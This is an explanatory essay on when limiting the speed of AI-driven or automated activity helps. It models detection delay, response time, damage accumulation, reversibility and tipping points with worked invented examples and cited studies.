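# When Slowing AI-Driven Change Buys Time: Detection Delay, Damage Rate and Reversibility

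## What it means for a limit on speed to buy time

A throttle is any limit on how fast an activity may run or spread. One example is a cap on the number of requests a computer service will answer in an hour. Another is a staged release, in which a company gives a new product to a small group first and widens the group if nothing goes wrong. A third is a fixed waiting period after developers train a new AI model, during which nobody may use it for a specified purpose. The usual argument for throttles is that they give people more time to notice a harm and stop it. Whether they do depends on how long noticing and stopping take, and on how much damage builds up in the meantime.

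Suppose an insurer's automated system decides 2,000 claims a day and wrongly refuses 40 of them. A reviewer samples the refusals once a week, so the fault goes unnoticed for seven days. Confirming it, getting a manager's approval and switching the system off take three more days. By then the system has refused 400 valid claims. At half speed, it would have refused 200 in the same ten days.

Whether that is good enough depends on how many files the insurer's staff can reopen before the claimants' right of appeal lapses. Suppose they can reopen 300. At half speed the insurer can then correct all 200 mistakes, whereas full speed would leave 100 people without their money. Full speed would have been tolerable too if the staff could reopen 1,000 files, but if they could reopen only 100, the insurer would have had to cut the speed to a quarter. Slowing down also makes customers wait. With claims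 still arriving at 2,000 a day, 10,000 customers would be waiting for a decision by the tenth day at half speed.

The benefit of slowing down in this example depends largely on two features. Wrong refusals fall in proportion to speed, which may not be true of every kind of harm, and the weekly review happens on the same day however fast the system runs. An insurer that waited for a certain number of complaints before investigating would find the fault later at half speed, and could lose some or all of the benefit.

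### From the first harm to the stop

The interval is marked by five events: harm begins, a log or file records it, a person recognises the record as a sign of harm, someone with authority decides to act, and the activity stops. Detection latency is the time from the start of harm until someone recognises it, which is seven days for the insurer. Response time runs from recognition until the harm stops, including both the decision and its execution, and is three days for the insurer. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, argues that operators should judge safeguards by the whole time from the onset of unsafe behaviour to effective containment, whereas most research reports only how accurately or quickly a detector works.

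Detecting a problem early does not guarantee stopping it quickly. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 serious failures between April and June 2025 in Microsoft's services for running large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Automatic monitors caught about 74% of them before a customer reported anything. But a quarter of the incidents took about 32 hours or longer from onset to mitigation in April, and about 49 hours or longer in May, which the engineers attributed to the time needed for manual repairs. In a more extreme case, in February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight told ground control that he had hijacked the plane, so detection took almost no time. The plane still landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without an escort because the Swiss Air Force did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays, as Farhang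 and Grossklags recount in *When to Invest in Security?* (2017).

The gap between recording a harm and recognising it is easier to overlook. The British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, in use from 1999, produced discrepancies in branch accounts that led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters, the people who ran the branches. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, points out that the Post Office logged the discrepancies, audited them and acted on them. The records existed for years, but the auditors took them as the truth about the branches rather than as evidence of a fault in the software.

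A record does not count as detection if nobody reads it or everybody misreads it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive applies the same principle to chemical plants. Under its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm that a plant counts as reducing the risk of a major accident must include the sensor, the device that announces the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses to act.

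*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) observes that an AI system can keep returning answers on time and in the expected format while the answers get worse, and that a monitor designed to catch outages will report it as healthy. Bajaj collected 36 public incidents and classed 19 as silent, meaning that no alert fired and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The median time to detection ranged from 2 hours for infrastructure failures to 30 days for failures of the evaluation tools themselves. Each category has only a handful of cases, mostly from court papers, regulators' files and the press, so the wide range is more credible than either median.

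Software can detect a harm very quickly if someone has already written a rule describing it. *AIR* (2026) presents an incident-response system for AI agents, which are programs that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, and reports that checking for an incident took a small fraction of the agent's running time. However, that measurement starts when a rule triggers, so it excludes harms that no rule anticipates. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), providers may be unable to see some harms at all, particularly those with diffuse effects.

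Recognizing a problem is also not enough to stop it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists what a human reviewer needs for oversight to be more than a formality, namely clear enough evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to step in and a practical way to change what happens next. The insurer's weekly reviewer has the evidence and the time but not the authority, which is one reason the response takes three days.

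### The terms and the condition

| Term | Meaning | In the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | any limit on how fast an activity may run or spread | a cap on claims decided per day |
| Slowdown factor (k) | how many times slower the activity runs under the throttle | 2, or half speed |
| Detection latency | time from the start of harm until someone recognises it as harm | 7 days |
| Response time | time from recognition until the harm stops, including the decision and its execution | 3 days |
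| Damage rate (r) | harm done per unit of time without a throttle | 40 wrong refusals a day |
| Tolerance (D*) | accumulated damage beyond which the outcome is intolerable or nobody can undo it | 300 wrong refusals |
| Repair rate | fraction of existing damage that people undo per unit of time; zero means irreversible damage | zero during the ten days, since staff reopen files only afterwards |
| Exposure | one occasion on which the activity can do harm and someone can observe it | one claim decided |

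The damage done before the stop must stay below the tolerance. A limit on speed is most clearly justified when the damage would exceed the tolerance at full speed but not at the slower speed.

Tolerance here is an amount of damage, not a length of time. Financial regulation has a related idea, the "impact tolerance", which *The AI Resilience Gap* describes as a limit on how long an outage may last. Duration is a reasonable proxy for damage when a service is down, but a poor one when the service is running and giving wrong answers, because ten days of wrong refusals may do trivial or ruinous harm depending on how many there are each day. If people repair damage as it arises, the total may level off well below the tolerance.

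### Two earlier versions of the condition

Winn Schwartau, in *Time-based security explained* (1998), and in a book the following year, proposed a rule for defending computer networks. A system is secure if its protection time exceeds detection time plus reaction time, or P > D + R. Protection time is how long the defences hold out, like the minutes a vault door withstands a torch. In a later article Schwartau applies the rule to a jewellery shop. The plate-glass window holds for no time at all, the alarm goes off within a second, and the robbers reckon on two minutes before the police arrive, so they have 121 seconds to steal what they can. The network example has the same form: ten seconds for software to detect an intruder, two minutes to notify someone, five for that person to reach a place where they can act, and two to fix the problem. Schwartau doubts that anyone can measure the protection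 time of a network and so sets it at zero, which leaves the intruder's nine minutes and ten seconds as the measure of risk. (Schwartau's name for this span is "exposure", a different sense from the one in the table.)

Schwartau leaves each network's owner to work out how much damage an intruder could do in nine minutes and ten seconds, so his formula omits damage rate, tolerance and repair. That omission is serious for anyone judging a throttle. The insurer has no protection time either, since harm begins with the first wrong refusal, and the formula would give ten days at both full speed and half speed. It would not count the 200 people spared a refusal at half speed.

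The rule also assumes that detection happens. Farhang and Grossklags looked at 150 hacking and malware incidents with an exact discovery time and found that discovery took 198 days on average, with a range from 10 hours to six years. Only five incidents in their data had an exact time for the data theft. In all four that allow a comparison, the thieves had taken data out before anyone discovered the intrusion, though four cases prove little.

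Extra protection time can be worthless if it comes before detection. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, an American military handbook on securing buildings, counts a barrier's delay from the first point where the defenders detect the intruder. A fence outside the first sensor adds the same number of minutes to P and to D, so it gives the defenders no more time to respond.

Process safety time, the equivalent idea in industrial engineering, comes closer to including a damage rate. It is the interval between a fault in a plant and the hazardous event that follows if no safety system acts. Brown (2000), in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, explains that the interval matters because, in a system without a backup, automatic tests must find a fault early enough for the plant to reach a safe state before that event. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination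 of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate the interval by dividing the distance between the alarm point and the danger limit by the speed at which the process moves towards the limit. In one of their cases, the alarm for a gas compressor's discharge temperature sounds at 80°C and the design limit is 120°C, so the operators have as long as the gas takes to heat up by 40 degrees, which doubles if the heating rate is halved.

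The arithmetic behind a throttle can also show that people are too slow to help. An operator has to detect the problem, understand it, decide and act, and industry guidance allows at least 20 to 30 minutes for this. Akintoye and Harrow found much less time in every scenario they simulated, so they concluded that an alarm could not count as a layer of protection in any of them. Sometimes a throttle can itself be the response. For example, cutting the flow to under 10% within a minute may be enough for some heating equipment, while other processes need a tight shut-off within seconds, according to the guidance on process safety systems in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008).

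Engineers have had trouble defining where the interval ends. Kenexis' *Determining Process Safety Time (now MERT) Focus on Fired Heater Applications* explains that designers could never use the whole interval, so the next edition of the main standard will replace it with a "maximum event response time". Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes a later wording, in which the interval ends at the deadline for completing the protective action. It also notes that engineers add up the longest possible delays, not the typical ones. Using the longest delays would also make sense when estimating detection latency for an AI system, because Bajaj's figures vary so widely.

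Process safety time leaves out gradual loss. It assumes one dangerous event, a known limit and an instrument that measures the right quantity. The public is unharmed until the vessel bursts, so no damage accumulates or needs repair before then. Akintoye and Harrow also start counting at the alarm point, which leaves out the time between the fault and the alarm. That omission may be small in a refinery, but for the insurer it would remove seven of the ten days.

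### Three meanings of "buying time"

People use the phrase for three different gains, and a throttle can deliver one without the others.

Buying time can mean postponing a date. If the insurer launches its system a month late and does nothing useful with the month, it will refuse the same 400 valid claims a month later. The delay helps only if people use it, for example to train a second reviewer or fix the fault.

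A limit on speed can also mean a longer period of observation before the next step. The insurer could let the system decide 50 claims a day for the first four weeks. At the same error rate, it would wrongly refuse one a day, 28 in all, and the reviewer would have four chances to spot the pattern before the system took on the full load. The benefit depends on how the interval between steps compares with the time people need to judge the last one. Sienicki and Sienicki use the term "control lag" for important changes to a system coming faster than people can assess them and respond. They add that lag does not prove that safeguards are failing, since existing restrictions may already cover a change and developers can hold the next one back.

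Buying time can also mean reducing the damage done before a stop, as half speed does in the original example. The dates and the reviewer's time to look stay the same, but less harm occurs over the same ten days. A waiting period for a new AI model instead postpones its use. It also adds observation if somebody examines the model during the wait, but it doesn't change the damage rate once the wait is over.

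When a throttle takes effect also matters. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) includes limits on a model's hourly output among the measures a developer can take after release, and describes a fictional case. A company raises its hourly cap on prompts, which makes it practical to run AI agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour. Journalists later discover that political operatives have used such agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company learns of this from the press, restores the cap for most customers and keeps it for several months while it tracks down those responsible. The restored cap lowers the damage rate from that day on, but the campaign had already run at full speed for as long as the company was unaware of it.

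## How much damage builds up before a stop

How much an activity needs to slow down depends on how its harm accumulates. Harm may add up steadily, partly heal, multiply, or arrive in one irreversible event. The cases below compare these patterns using an invented activity, and all its figures are made up, including those added later. At full speed, the activity does 100 units of harm a day, and the most harm that can be tolerated is 500 units in total. People recognise the harm after 16 days and take another 14 to stop it, a total delay of 30 days. The detection latency stays at 16 days unless stated otherwise, although slowing an activity can also delay the discovery of its harm.

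### Steady damage

If every day adds the same amount of harm and nothing removes any, the total at the time of the stop is

total damage = r × (detection latency + response time) / k

The total must not exceed the tolerance D*, so

k ≥ r × (detection latency + response time) / D*

At full speed, the activity in this invented example does 3,000 units of harm in the 30 days before it stops, six times the tolerance of 500. The damage passes 500 units on day five, eleven days before anyone recognises it. To stay within the tolerance, the activity has to run at one-sixth of its normal speed or slower. At one-sixth speed (k = 6), the damage reaches 500 units just as the activity stops.

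Half speed would avoid 1,500 units of harm but leave another 1,500, three times the tolerance. The value of that reduction depends on what the tolerance represents. If each unit is one person injured, half speed spares 1,500 people. If 500 units is the loss that bankrupts a company, even a throttle with k = 5 would not save it, because cutting its business by four-fifths would still leave losses of 600 units.

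Shortening the delay works just as well as slowing down. If people could recognise and stop the harm within 10 days, k = 2 would be enough. Long delays make a throttle impractical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts AI capabilities that improve from month to month with major legislation that typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. If stopping the hypothetical activity required a new law that took two years, k would have to be about 149.

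A throttle that starts only when people recognise the harm, like the restored cap on prompts, is useless here, because 1,600 units of damage have built up by then.

The same arithmetic applies over seconds. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, describes an AI trading agent whose borrowing drifts towards a limit. The agent starts 2 units below the limit and drifts by 0.1 units a second, so it breaches the limit after 20 seconds. A monitor that takes a reading every tenth of a second needs about 3.5 seconds to detect the problem, and the response takes another 0.05 seconds, which leaves about 16 seconds to spare. If the monitor takes a reading only every 30 seconds, the paper's formula gives a detection delay of about 17 and a half minutes. The drift would then have to be more than 50 times slower for the monitor to catch it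 before the breach, even if a slower drift were no harder to detect. These figures are also illustrative.

Their model also includes random fluctuation, so a k that only just meets the condition is risky. When detection and reaction take exactly as long as the drift takes to reach the limit, the chance of a breach is at least one half.

### Damage that heals

Now suppose that 10% of the existing damage disappears each day. At first the activity does harm faster than repair removes it. But the amount repaired grows with the amount of damage, and at 1,000 units repair removes 100 a day, as much as the activity adds. The damage levels off there. In general,

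long-run damage = r / (k × repair rate)

At half speed (k = 2), the activity adds 50 units a day and the damage levels off at 500. This is within the tolerance, even if nobody ever notices the damage.

In this case, a reliable stop on day 30 lowers the required k only from 2 to 1.9. The damage after t days is the long-run level multiplied by 1 − e^(−repair rate × t), which comes to about 950 units after 30 days at full speed.

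This result holds only if repair happens without anyone recognising the problem, as when a nightly job restores files from a backup or customers correct their own bills. It does not apply to the insurer whose staff reopen files only after switching the system off. Repair must also keep up as the damage grows. If a team can fix at most 40 units of harm a day and 50 arrive at half speed, its backlog grows by 10 a day and passes the tolerance after 50 days. At k = 2.5, the team clears each day's harm and has no backlog.

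Often people can repair only some of the harm, and only if they find it early enough. Nagaraj and Lee express this as

recoverability = chance of detecting the harm in time × chance of repairing it once detected

They multiply the size of the harm by one minus recoverability to get the remaining severity. For example, suppose the operators of the invented activity catch 80% of the harm in time and can undo half of what they catch. Recoverability is then 40%, so 1,800 of the 3,000 units remain and the required k falls from 6 to 3.6. Even with perfect detection, k would fall only to 3, because the operators could still undo only half of the harm.

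The formula helps in judging a throttle because slowing down can raise the chance of timely detection without making anything easier to repair. But it can understate the expected loss if people estimate each part separately. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a capable attacker deletes logs and races the repair team, so recoverability falls in the cases where the harm is largest. In their simulated example, where an attack also makes harmful actions more likely and widens their reach, the expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the separate averages.

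Tests of AI agents suggest that extra time may matter less for repair than the formula implies. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from their own errors, analyzed 30 runs of one function-calling test, in which agents operate software through set commands, to find when each error became impossible to fix. In all nine runs where that moment could be located exactly, it was the erroneous action itself. Another 14 errors were still fixable when the run ended. A longer interval before the next action would therefore have come too late for the nine errors and been unnecessary for the 14. Thirty runs are too few to be conclusive, and the pattern would be quite different in a business process that closes its books every Friday. Agents also often failed to make repairs that were possible. At 57 test points where a fix was known to exist, the best model completed only 54%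 of the recoveries in two of the test suites when it had a plan to follow, and half of the twelve models completed fewer than 10%.

### Damage that multiplies

Some harm grows in proportion to what is already there, as when each infected computer infects others. Let g be the growth rate at full speed, and suppose that the throttle divides it by k. If people recognise the harm when it has reached size D1, then by the time they stop it the damage is

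D1 × e^(g × response time / k)

Keeping this within the tolerance requires

k ≥ g × response time / ln(D*/D1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that the harm doubles every day, so that g is about 0.69, and that people notice it at 5 units, 1% of the tolerance. From 5 units it can double about 6.6 times before it reaches 500. The response takes 14 days, so the harm must take at least 2.1 days to double, and k must be about 2.1.

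The calculated slowdown of 2.1 is much smaller than the 6 that steady damage needs, but an error does far more harm. At full speed, damage grows from 5 units to 81,920 in 14 days. At half speed it reaches 640, which is still too much, and at one-third speed about 127. If the response took 28 days instead of 14, damage from an activity slowed by a factor of 2.1 would reach 50,000 units, a hundred times the tolerance. In the steady case, with k = 6, doubling the whole delay would only double the damage to 1,000.

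Early recognition lowers the required k. If people noticed the harm at 10% of the tolerance instead of 1%, the required k would double to 4.2.

Detection latency drops out of this formula because people recognise the harm by its size. Under the throttle, they notice it later but at the same size. If an inspection on a fixed date were certain to find the harm, a smaller k would be enough. Suppose the harm starts at one unit and reaches 5 units after about 2.3 days at full speed. If an inspector were certain to find it at that time, whatever its size, k = 1.8 would be enough, because the throttle would also reduce the damage present at the inspection.

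Limiting how many people use a product at first delays the harm but does not by itself slow its growth. If the harm doubles daily, halving the starting group means it reaches any given level one day later. If people recognise the harm only when it reaches 5 units, they also recognise it a day later, so the damage at the stop is the same. The limit helps only if it also slows the spread, or if an investigation is already under way while the harm is small.

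A throttle also doesn't necessarily prevent an outbreak. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of faults that pass from one AI agent to another, an outbreak dies out if each incident causes fewer than one further incident on average, and the number of incidents multiplies if each causes more than one. Splitting the agents into isolated groups divides that average by the number of groups, so two groups would reduce an average of 1.5 to 0.75. Slowing all the agents equally would only delay the same number of further incidents, unless someone repairs agents in the meantime.

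Slowing down can stop damage from growing if people also repair it. If harm would double daily at full speed and people repair 10% of the damage each day, new harm and repair balance at a k of about 7, and the damage shrinks at any higher k. A much smaller k is enough when a stop is certain within 14 days, but the operator then depends on that stop happening.

### A single irreversible event

Suppose instead that the activity performs 100 actions a day. Almost all are harmless, but on average one in 100,000 does 1,000 units of irreversible damage at once. A single such action does twice the tolerated damage, however quickly people recognise it.

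Slowing down does lower the chance of such an event in any given period. If h is the chance per action and n the number of actions, the chance of at least one event is 1 − (1 − h)^n, the formula that Nagaraj and Lee use for an agent taking many steps between reviews. Thirty days at full speed means 3,000 actions and a chance of about 3%. With k = 6, the same month has 500 actions and a chance of about 0.5%. But the chance per action is unchanged, so after 180 days, when the slower activity has also performed 3,000 actions, the chance is again about 3%. Over ten years, the chance is about 46% at the slower speed and 97% at full speed.

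Whether to measure by month or by number of actions depends on the purpose of the activity. A bank that has to make a fixed number of payments gains nothing in this respect by spreading them over more days. A laboratory that needs one more month to finish a safeguard does gain from slowing down, because it takes fewer risks before the safeguard is ready.

Slowing down can increase the total risk if some of the danger depends on time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how fast an AI laboratory should advance and divides the hazard into two parts. One builds up for as long as the laboratory stays at a given level of capability, as the risk of theft might. The other comes with each step of progress. A slower laboratory takes the same steps but spends longer at each level, so it accumulates more of the first hazard and the same amount of the second. The paper proves that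 slowing down adds risk when safety research achieves nothing or very little. The argument for slowing down therefore depends on how much safety work people get done in the extra time.

Nagaraj and Lee go further and prove that nothing an operator does while an agent is running can change the probability of an instantaneous, irreversible event. More monitors, faster readings and greater powers to intervene do not help, because a system that reacts to an event cannot act before it. The proof assumes that intervening while the agent runs does not affect how often such events occur. This assumption is reasonable for an alarm but less so for a cap on the number of actions, which gives the event fewer chances to happen each day. The proof therefore does not show that such a cap is useless in the short run. Over an unlimited period, however, any constant rate of events above zero makes at least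 one almost certain.

One solution is to find a precursor, a warning sign that comes before the irreversible event. Suppose that people recognise a near miss and need their usual 14 days to stop the activity. At full speed, another 1,400 actions take place in that time, with a 1.4% chance of disaster. If the activity is slowed by a factor of k = 6, about 233 take place, and the chance is about 0.2%. Slowing down is now useful because people can respond before the damage occurs. But this works only if the near miss reliably comes first and somebody treats it as a warning.

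Prevention instead removes the dangerous action or makes it less likely. Nagaraj and Lee's examples are trading firms that block oversized orders before they reach the market and companies that remove a customer-service agent's permission to make payments. They also count as prevention a compulsory delay between starting an action and making it final, such as a settlement period for a payment. People can cancel the action during the delay, which makes it reversible. The delay must be longer than detection and response combined, so the invented activity would need to hold each action for more than 30 days.

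If the event has no precursor and there is no way to prevent it, the only option left is to limit total exposure permanently. To keep the chance of disaster below 1%, the invented activity can perform about 1,000 actions in total, which is ten days' work at full speed. Spreading them over ten years would require a k of about 363. Slowing down that much is close to giving up the activity, and it may be more honest to decide directly whether 1,000 actions are worth a 1% chance of disaster.

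### Limits that a system can exceed for a while

Some systems respond slowly enough to survive exceeding their tolerance temporarily, whereas a fixed tolerance implies that crossing it is immediately fatal. Climate scientists have studied this for tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate, such as an ice sheet, moves to a different state and does not return when temperatures fall.

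In *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021) modelled the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. They set its threshold at 4°C of global warming and compared two paths back to 1.5°C. On the first path, warming exceeded the threshold by only 1°C but took about 3,500 years to stabilise, and the circulation collapsed from 9 million to 2 million cubic metres of water a second. On the second, warming exceeded the threshold by 2°C but stabilised after 1,150 years, and the circulation recovered.

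For an overshoot that rises and falls symmetrically, the condition for avoiding collapse is

relative overshoot < 16 × (recovery time / time above the threshold)²

The relative overshoot is how far conditions exceed the threshold, divided by the distance between the threshold and the level to which conditions eventually return. The recovery time is how long the system takes to recover from a small disturbance. If an overshoot lasts twice as long, the system can tolerate only a quarter as much of it.

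A throttle that lowers peak pressure can therefore still tip a system if it prolongs the time above the threshold. Suppose a system has a threshold at 500 units of pressure and a recovery time of 10 days, and the pressure eventually returns to zero. If the pressure peaks at 1,000 and stays above the threshold for 30 days, the relative overshoot is 1, which is below the rule's limit of about 1.8. If a throttle lowers the peak to 750 but makes the rise and fall take twice as long, the relative overshoot is only 0.5, but it lasts 60 days and the limit drops to 0.44, so the slower path tips the system. A throttle helps if it keeps the pressure below the threshold or shortens the time above it, but it can do harm if it slows the fall in pressure as much as the rise.

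The recovery time matters as much as the height of the threshold. In the same study, warming that peaked at 3.5°C and took 350 years to return to 1.5°C destroyed the ice cap but spared the Amazon forest, because temperatures never crossed the forest's threshold. Warming that peaked at 5°C and returned in 120 years killed the forest but spared the ice cap. Ritchie and colleagues conclude that the fast-reacting parts of the climate determine the safe peak, and the slow ones the safe long-term level.

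The exact boundary is unreliable. *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (Ritchie, 2017) derived the rule for conditions that change slowly, and the climate study used very simple models with thresholds chosen in advance. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) finds that the safe size of a short overshoot is substantially smaller than the earlier rule implied.

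Systems can also push one another over their thresholds. In *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems*, Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues (2026) studied a slow system that affects a fast one. They found that the outcome for the fast system depends on how strongly the two are connected and how much slower the first system is. The fast system never crossed its threshold when the connection was weak, crossed and came back when it was somewhat stronger, and tipped when it was strong. In one of their examples, the pressure on the fast system is proportional to how fast the slow one changes, so slowing that change directly reduces the overshoot.

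### When speed itself causes the failure

A system can also fail without crossing any critical level, because conditions change faster than it can adjust. Researchers call this rate-induced tipping. *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023) explains it with a ball in a valley next to a hill. A change in conditions moves the whole landscape sideways. If the landscape moves slowly, the ball rolls along with the valley. If it moves quickly, the hilltop passes under the ball before the ball can follow, and the ball rolls down the other side. The valley stays just as deep and the landscape ends up in the same place in both cases.

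England's electricity grid came close to a blackout after a football semi-final in 1990. The operators had prepared for high demand at the end of the match, when viewers would switch on appliances, but had not planned for extra time and penalties. When the match ended, demand rose too fast for them to react. According to the 2023 review, the problem was the speed of the increase, since the operators had expected the peak.

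The required slowdown in such a system is

k ≥ speed of change without a throttle / fastest speed the system can follow

If an activity changes conditions by 100 units a day and the system can follow only 40, the activity must be slowed by a factor k of at least 2.5. This condition doesn't depend on detection latency or response time, so a throttle can prevent the failure even if nobody is watching. However, the critical speed is hard to know. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) explains that it is well defined when an ecosystem moves from one steady state to another, but less straightforward when the ecosystem's state before or after the change is more complicated than a steady state.

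A small slowdown is sometimes worse than none when conditions change only briefly. Ritchie and colleagues simulated a power grid in which demand rose and then fell back to its original level. A gradual enough rise did no damage, and a very short pulse ended before the grid could react. At speeds in between, the grid suffered a temporary drop in voltage or a complete blackout. Slowing the shortest pulse could therefore cause a blackout. Reversing a change too quickly can also cause a collapse, even when the aim is to stay below a dangerous level. These deliberately simple models show what can happen, but they can't be used to predict the critical speed of a real grid.

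Societies may have similar limits, although nobody has measured a critical speed for them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it as plausible that the costs of moving to a new technology rise with the speed of change, and that regulators and legal institutions would lag behind rapidly accelerating AI. Its example is the labour market, where some economists argue that the surge in Chinese imports was costly partly because it came so fast. If the daily cost of a transition rose with the square of its speed, making the same change at half speed would take twice as long at a quarter of the daily cost. The total cost would be halved, even if nobody detected a problem or stopped the change.

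### The slowdown required in each case

The figures below all describe the invented activity. The required k varies so much because the harm accumulates differently in each case, so it is worth finding out how a harm accumulates before debating the exact size of a cap.

| How the harm behaves | Condition | Invented figures | Required k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up steadily | k ≥ r × (detection latency + response time) / D* | 100 units a day, 30 days, tolerance of 500 | 6 |
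| Adds up steadily, but people can recover some of it | The same, multiplied by (1 − recoverability) | 40% recoverable | 3.6 |
| A fixed share heals each day | k ≥ r / (repair rate × D*) | 10% repaired daily | 2, even without a stop |
| A team repairs up to a fixed amount each day | k ≥ r / daily repair capacity | 40 units repaired daily | 2.5 to avoid a backlog |
| Multiplies until people stop it | k ≥ g × response time / ln(D*/D1) | Doubles daily, noticed at 5 units, 14 days to respond | About 2.1 |
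| Multiplies while a fixed share heals | k ≥ g / repair rate | Doubles daily, 10% repaired daily | About 7 to stop the growth |
| One irreversible event exceeds the tolerance | No finite k is safe forever; a fixed period needs a limit on total actions | 1 in 100,000 actions, at most a 1% chance in ten years | About 363 |
| The system survives a brief overshoot | Relative overshoot < 16 × (recovery time / time above threshold)² | Recovery time of 10 days | No single value; slowing the retreat can make matters worse |
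| The system fails if conditions change too fast | k ≥ speed of change / fastest speed the system can follow | 100 units a day against 40 | 2.5 for a lasting change |

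## Why slowing a process can also slow the discovery of its harm

The calculations so far mostly assumed a detection latency of 16 days, however slowly the activity ran. That is realistic only when throttling the activity doesn't change the date on which people find the harm. If they find it by counting cases, or by noticing more cases than usual, slowing the activity gives them less evidence each day, so detection takes longer. The throttle can then lose some or all of its benefit, and under some conditions it increases the damage.

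### Harm that appears on a fixed date

An audit due on 31 March happens that day however fast the process runs, so the earlier formula for steady damage still applies if the auditor is as likely to find the fault as before. This is usually true of an auditor who reads a fixed number of files, because slowing the process doesn't change the proportion of bad files. An auditor who looks only for unusually large total losses may miss the fault when losses build up more slowly.

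Some harms take time to develop. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), an international guideline on testing drugs meant for long-term use, notes that most side effects first occur within a few months, but that some serious ones may appear only after more than six months. It therefore expects companies to treat 300 to 600 patients for six months and 100 for at least a year. Treating 1,200 people for one month gives the same 1,200 patient-months as treating 100 people for a year, but it would not reveal a side effect that takes eight months to develop.

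Slowing a drug's rollout limits delayed harm because fewer people take the drug before anyone falls ill. Suppose 1,000 new patients start a drug each month, and it injures 1% of them six months later. By the time the first patients fall ill, 6,000 people have started the drug and about 60 of them will be injured, even if doctors stop prescribing it that day. If only a third as many patients started each month, 2,000 people would have started the drug by then and about 20 would be injured. But doctors would see three or four cases in the first month instead of ten, and might need longer to connect them to the drug.

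### Harm that appears after enough exposures

Sometimes people recognise a harm only after a certain number of exposures, whenever those take place. Economists call this learning by doing, as opposed to learning by waiting. If recognition takes N exposures and each does an average harm of h, the damage before detection is N × h at any speed. Only the damage during the response falls:

total damage = N × h + r × response time / k

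To keep this within the tolerance requires

k ≥ r × response time / (D* − N × h)

If N × h is as large as the tolerance or larger, no slowdown is enough.

The insurer would be in this position if it relied on complaints instead of a weekly review. Suppose one in ten wrongly refused customers complains, and the insurer investigates after 20 complaints. By then it will have refused 200 valid claims, which takes five days at full speed or ten at half speed. During the three-day response, it refuses another 120 at full speed or 60 at half speed, for totals of 320 and 260. Half speed therefore spares 60 people, compared with 200 under the weekly review, though it still keeps the total below the 300 files that staff can reopen. If only one in 20 complained, the insurer would refuse 400 valid claims before it began to investigate, and no cap on speed would keep the total within what staff can reopen.

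Suppose each of the 100 daily exposures in the invented activity does one unit of harm, and people recognise the harm after 300 exposures. With a 14-day response, keeping total harm within the tolerance then requires slowing the activity by a factor of k = 7, so recognition takes 21 days instead of three. Someone who assumed recognition would still take three days would calculate k = 3.4, and the harm would exceed the tolerance by more than 200 units.

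The size of N depends on how rare the harm is and how easily people recognise it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the "rule of three" as a rough guide for studies that find no cases of a suspected side effect. If none of n patients suffers it, the true risk could still be as high as 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. A 95% chance of seeing a harm that affects one patient in 1,000 therefore requires exposing about 3,000 people, of whom three will suffer it on average. The European Medicines Agency guideline expects a drug's trials to include about 1,500 people in total, and accepts that they will not characterise side effects rarer than one in 1,000. With 1,500 patients, there is a 22% chance of missing a one-in-1,000 harm and an 86% chance of missing a one-in-10,000 harm.

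The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Fifty cars would need 25 years, but if they killed people at that rate, about three people would die in either case. *Driving to Safety*, the RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, estimates that some demonstrations would take hundreds of billions of miles and concludes that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

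People recognise an unmistakable harm the first time it occurs. If only a fraction of cases reach someone who understands them, the number of cases needed for recognition is, on average, one divided by that fraction. This matters for AI systems because of their scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers typically test a language model on hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found queries for which a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more attempts.

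If a model answers a billion queries a day and one in ten million of its answers is dangerous, it gives 100 dangerous answers a day. If one in 1,000 of those leads to a report that the developer understands, the developer will learn of the problem after ten days on average, or after 100 days if a cap cuts use to a tenth. In both cases, the model will have given an average of 1,000 dangerous answers by then. Raising the share that leads to such a report to one in 100 would cut that average to 100 at either speed.

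### Harm hidden in ordinary variation

Many harms look like things that happen anyway. Patients who never took a drug also fall ill, and customers complain even about services that work well. To detect such a harm, people have to notice an increase, and the smaller the increase, the longer they have to watch before they can tell it from chance.

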